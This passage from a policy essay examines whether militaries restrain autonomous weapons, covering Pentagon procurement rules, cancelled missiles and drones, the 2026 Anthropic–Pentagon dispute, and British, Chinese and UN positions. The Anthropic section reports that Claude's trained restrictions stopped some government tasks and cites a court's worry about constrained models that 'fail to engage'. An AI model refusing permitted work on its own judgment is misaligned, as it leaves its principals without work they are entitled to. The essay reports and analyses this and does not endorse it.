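The people setting up the command want proof that its weapons work. MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare* describes an October letter in which they promised to use competitions, exercises and combat to decide which systems to buy in quantity, and said that no system would be "declared ready on paper". This is the attitude we would expect if Horowitz is right that militaries want reliable weapons.

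Whether a competition between drones helps prevent accidents depends on what the military counts. Suppose that drone A hits 60 targets in 100 attacks and makes six wrong engagements, while drone B hits 50 and makes one. A wins if the competition scores only hits. If it also subtracts three hits for each wrong engagement, B wins by 47 to 42. Hits are usually easier to count in combat than wrong engagements, particularly if the drone leaves no video.

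The Pentagon has also made it harder for officials to refuse requests to use defences against small drones. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces a Pentagon memorandum under which officials must treat delay as an operational risk. Anyone who denies a request must record the reason and send it to a central task force. If an official takes more than 30 days, the requester notifies Hegseth's office. Legal reviews should generally take ten days. The armed services no longer repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates a new risk.

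These rules do not remove the safety tests, and the memorandum says it authorises no compromise of public safety. Avoiding duplicate reviews may be sensible, but an official who must explain refusals but not approvals has a personal reason to approve. This reverses the incentive Horowitz expects, in which officers hesitate because they could be blamed for an accident.

CSIS goes further and argues that "indefinite caution is not a neutral posture", because Russia is learning from every autonomous attack it makes. It proposes that American forces experiment in training and exercises. If these included realistic jamming, civilians and friendly forces, they would produce evidence about failures that is rarely available from combat. CSIS also wants the directive to cover the software that assigns targets to many drones at once. At present, a fault in such software could misdirect a whole fleet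 even if no individual drone counts as autonomous.

### Weapons that the military gave up

If militaries fear autonomous weapons, we would expect them to refuse to buy some or take some out of service. The United States has done so with at least three weapons that searched for their own targets, but it had other reasons too in each case.

The Navy introduced the Tomahawk anti-ship missile in the early 1980s. It could fly about 460 kilometres, search an area of sea with its radar and attack a ship it found there. The Navy withdrew it in the 1990s without ever firing it in combat.

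The missile could fly farther than the ship launching it could see. It needed about half an hour to fly 460 kilometres at roughly 880 kilometres an hour. In that time a target moving at 30 knots could travel 29 kilometres in any direction, so it could be anywhere in a circle of about 2,600 square kilometres. If the report of the target's position was already an hour old at launch, the circle grew to about 22,500 square kilometres. The missile might home in on any merchant ship inside it.

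Fear of hitting the wrong ship was therefore a good reason not to fire, and so was fear of wasting an expensive missile on empty sea. The two are hard to separate because both came from not knowing where the target was. Neither fear explains why the Navy kept the missile for about a decade. In the early 1990s the Soviet fleet stopped being a serious threat, while the land-attack Tomahawk had proved useful in the Gulf War, so the Navy converted its anti-ship missiles to attack targets on land.

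The Navy's later purchases support this explanation. As China's fleet grew, the Navy again bought long-range anti-ship missiles, including a new Tomahawk that can receive updated instructions in flight. Changed needs probably explain both the withdrawal and the return. Concern about hitting the wrong target may explain why the new missile has a better connection to its operators, but that connection also makes it more likely to hit the right ship.

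**Tacit Rainbow** was a small jet-powered drone designed to circle over enemy territory and dive on radars when they switched on, much like the Harpy. The Pentagon cancelled it in 1991, as the Cold War was ending, after disappointing tests, delays and rising costs. There is little evidence that fear of hitting the wrong targets drove the decision. The cancellation fits the restraint argument only in the broad sense that the Pentagon declined to buy a weapon that did not work well, and it would presumably have cancelled a crewed aircraft with the same problems.

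The Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, or LOCAAS, is the most ambiguous case. This small munition was meant to find vehicles with its laser sensor, compare their shapes with stored models and attack the ones it recognised. The Air Force ended the programme in the 2000s without fielding it. Recognising a tank is much harder than homing in on a radar, so there was a real risk that LOCAAS would attack a bus or a friendly vehicle. Later designs based on it added a data link, which suggests that buyers wanted a person involved. However, by then American forces were fighting insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan and had few columns of enemy tanks to attack.

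None of the three is a clear case of a military giving up a useful, affordable weapon because it feared losing control, though LOCAAS comes closest. Such fears also do not stop every buyer, since Israel built the Harpy and sold it to several countries, including China. But a list of cancelled weapons leaves out those that officers rejected before they had a name or a budget, when caution would require giving up the least.

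### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, fought publicly over accident risk. Anthropic had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Seeks Court Rehearing In Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting*. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

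Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave reliability as the main reason for refusing to support fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons", and that using them in this way would endanger American troops as well as civilians. He left open using such weapons later, and thought they might prove critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the systems more reliable, but that the Pentagon had not accepted.

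Earlier on 26 February, the day of Amodei's statement, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the department had no interest in deploying autonomous weapons, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. He objected that a supplier's restrictions could jeopardise critical operations and put troops at risk. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic said the new contract wording it had received "made virtually no progress" on preventing the two uses.

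If Parnell was right about the Pentagon's intentions, the two sides agreed on what to do with Claude that year but disagreed about who would decide later. A military can plan to hold back and still refuse to sign a promise, because the promise would bind it in an emergency, when it might want to change its mind.

In March Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the defence supply chain under two laws. Anthropic sued over both designations. On 27 August a federal judge in San Francisco, Rita Lin, struck down one and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one.

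The appeals court majority in Washington accepted that restrictions on a model could make it unreliable. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing important operations to fail, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* adds that the restrictions trained into Claude had already stopped it from doing some tasks for government users. The court thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a defence system using Claude might "fail to engage". Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress wrote the law to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries, not to punish an American company that was open about its product's limits.

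Anthropic and the Pentagon both relied on the idea that soldiers need dependable weapons. Anthropic feared that a weapon would attack when it should not, as the Patriot did in 2003, while the Pentagon feared that one would fail to attack when it should, as happened at Dhahran in 1991. A military that wants reliable weapons does not necessarily keep people in control of them, and it may remove anything that could delay or prevent an attack, including a supplier's safeguards.

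On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

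On 20 November Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces his remarks. He complained that the company's terms barred Claude from managing battles and developing weapons. The restrictions he described are much broader than the two exceptions Amodei described in February, when he listed operational planning among Claude's existing military uses. Michael also said the Pentagon was not using Claude for war, although CNBC reported that it had used Anthropic's models in the Iran campaign after the talks collapsed.

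Anthropic's caution is weak evidence about militaries, because a company does not fight and has its own reputation to protect. The Pentagon's conduct is more informative. It said it had no plans for fully autonomous weapons, yet it cut off a supplier whose models it valued rather than accept a binding limit on their use in such weapons. Horowitz could still be right that the Pentagon is cautious when it is free to choose.

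### Britain, China and the UN talks

British policy also avoids promising that a person will select every target. The Ministry of Defence's 2022 AI policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*, opposed weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement". The ministry added that supervising a weapon in real time could sometimes be an unnecessary constraint, for example when defending a ship against hypersonic missiles. As in the American directive, people can meet the requirement by setting limits beforehand.

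A House of Lords committee recommended in its 2023 report, *Proceed with Caution*, that Britain adopt a working definition of autonomous weapons. The government declined, perhaps to avoid limiting itself in treaty negotiations. Without a definition, it is hard to tell which weapons the policy covers, or whether a particular weapon breaks it.

Chinese military writers worry about control for reasons Pentagon officials would recognize. *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, a 2024 study by Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles. Many of the writers doubted that AI systems were trustworthy enough for war, citing poor data, too little testing, and enemies who could deceive or attack the systems. Some thought these problems could lead to accidents or unwanted escalation.

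These articles are useful evidence because they were written mainly for other Chinese specialists, so their authors had little reason to reassure foreigners. They also complicate Horowitz's expectation that autocracies will accept more risk with AI. But the articles are not military orders, and researchers who describe a problem may also be asking for money to solve it. Many of the authors also wanted China to adopt military AI faster.

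China's diplomats have proposed a ban that would barely restrict China's armed forces. Under their definition, an autonomous weapon is unacceptable only if it is lethal, operates without human intervention throughout, cannot be stopped, attacks indiscriminately, and can learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Hardly any commander would want a weapon with all five features, so the proposal does show a shared fear of losing control, but it would not ban the Harpy or the Molniya.

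Countries in the wider UN talks on autonomous weapons agree more on the need for human control than on a treaty. UN Secretary-General António Guterres calls such weapons "morally repugnant" and wants a ban. In November 2025 more than 150 countries supported a General Assembly resolution on moving towards negotiations, but the United States and Russia voted against it. The separate talks in Geneva work by consensus, so any one government can block a result.

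The draft measures delegates have discussed in Geneva include limits on a weapon's targets, how long it operates and the area it covers. Directive 3000.09 already asks American commanders to think about time and area for their own reasons. Governments that oppose a treaty can therefore support these limits as good military practice while remaining free to decide how strict they should be.
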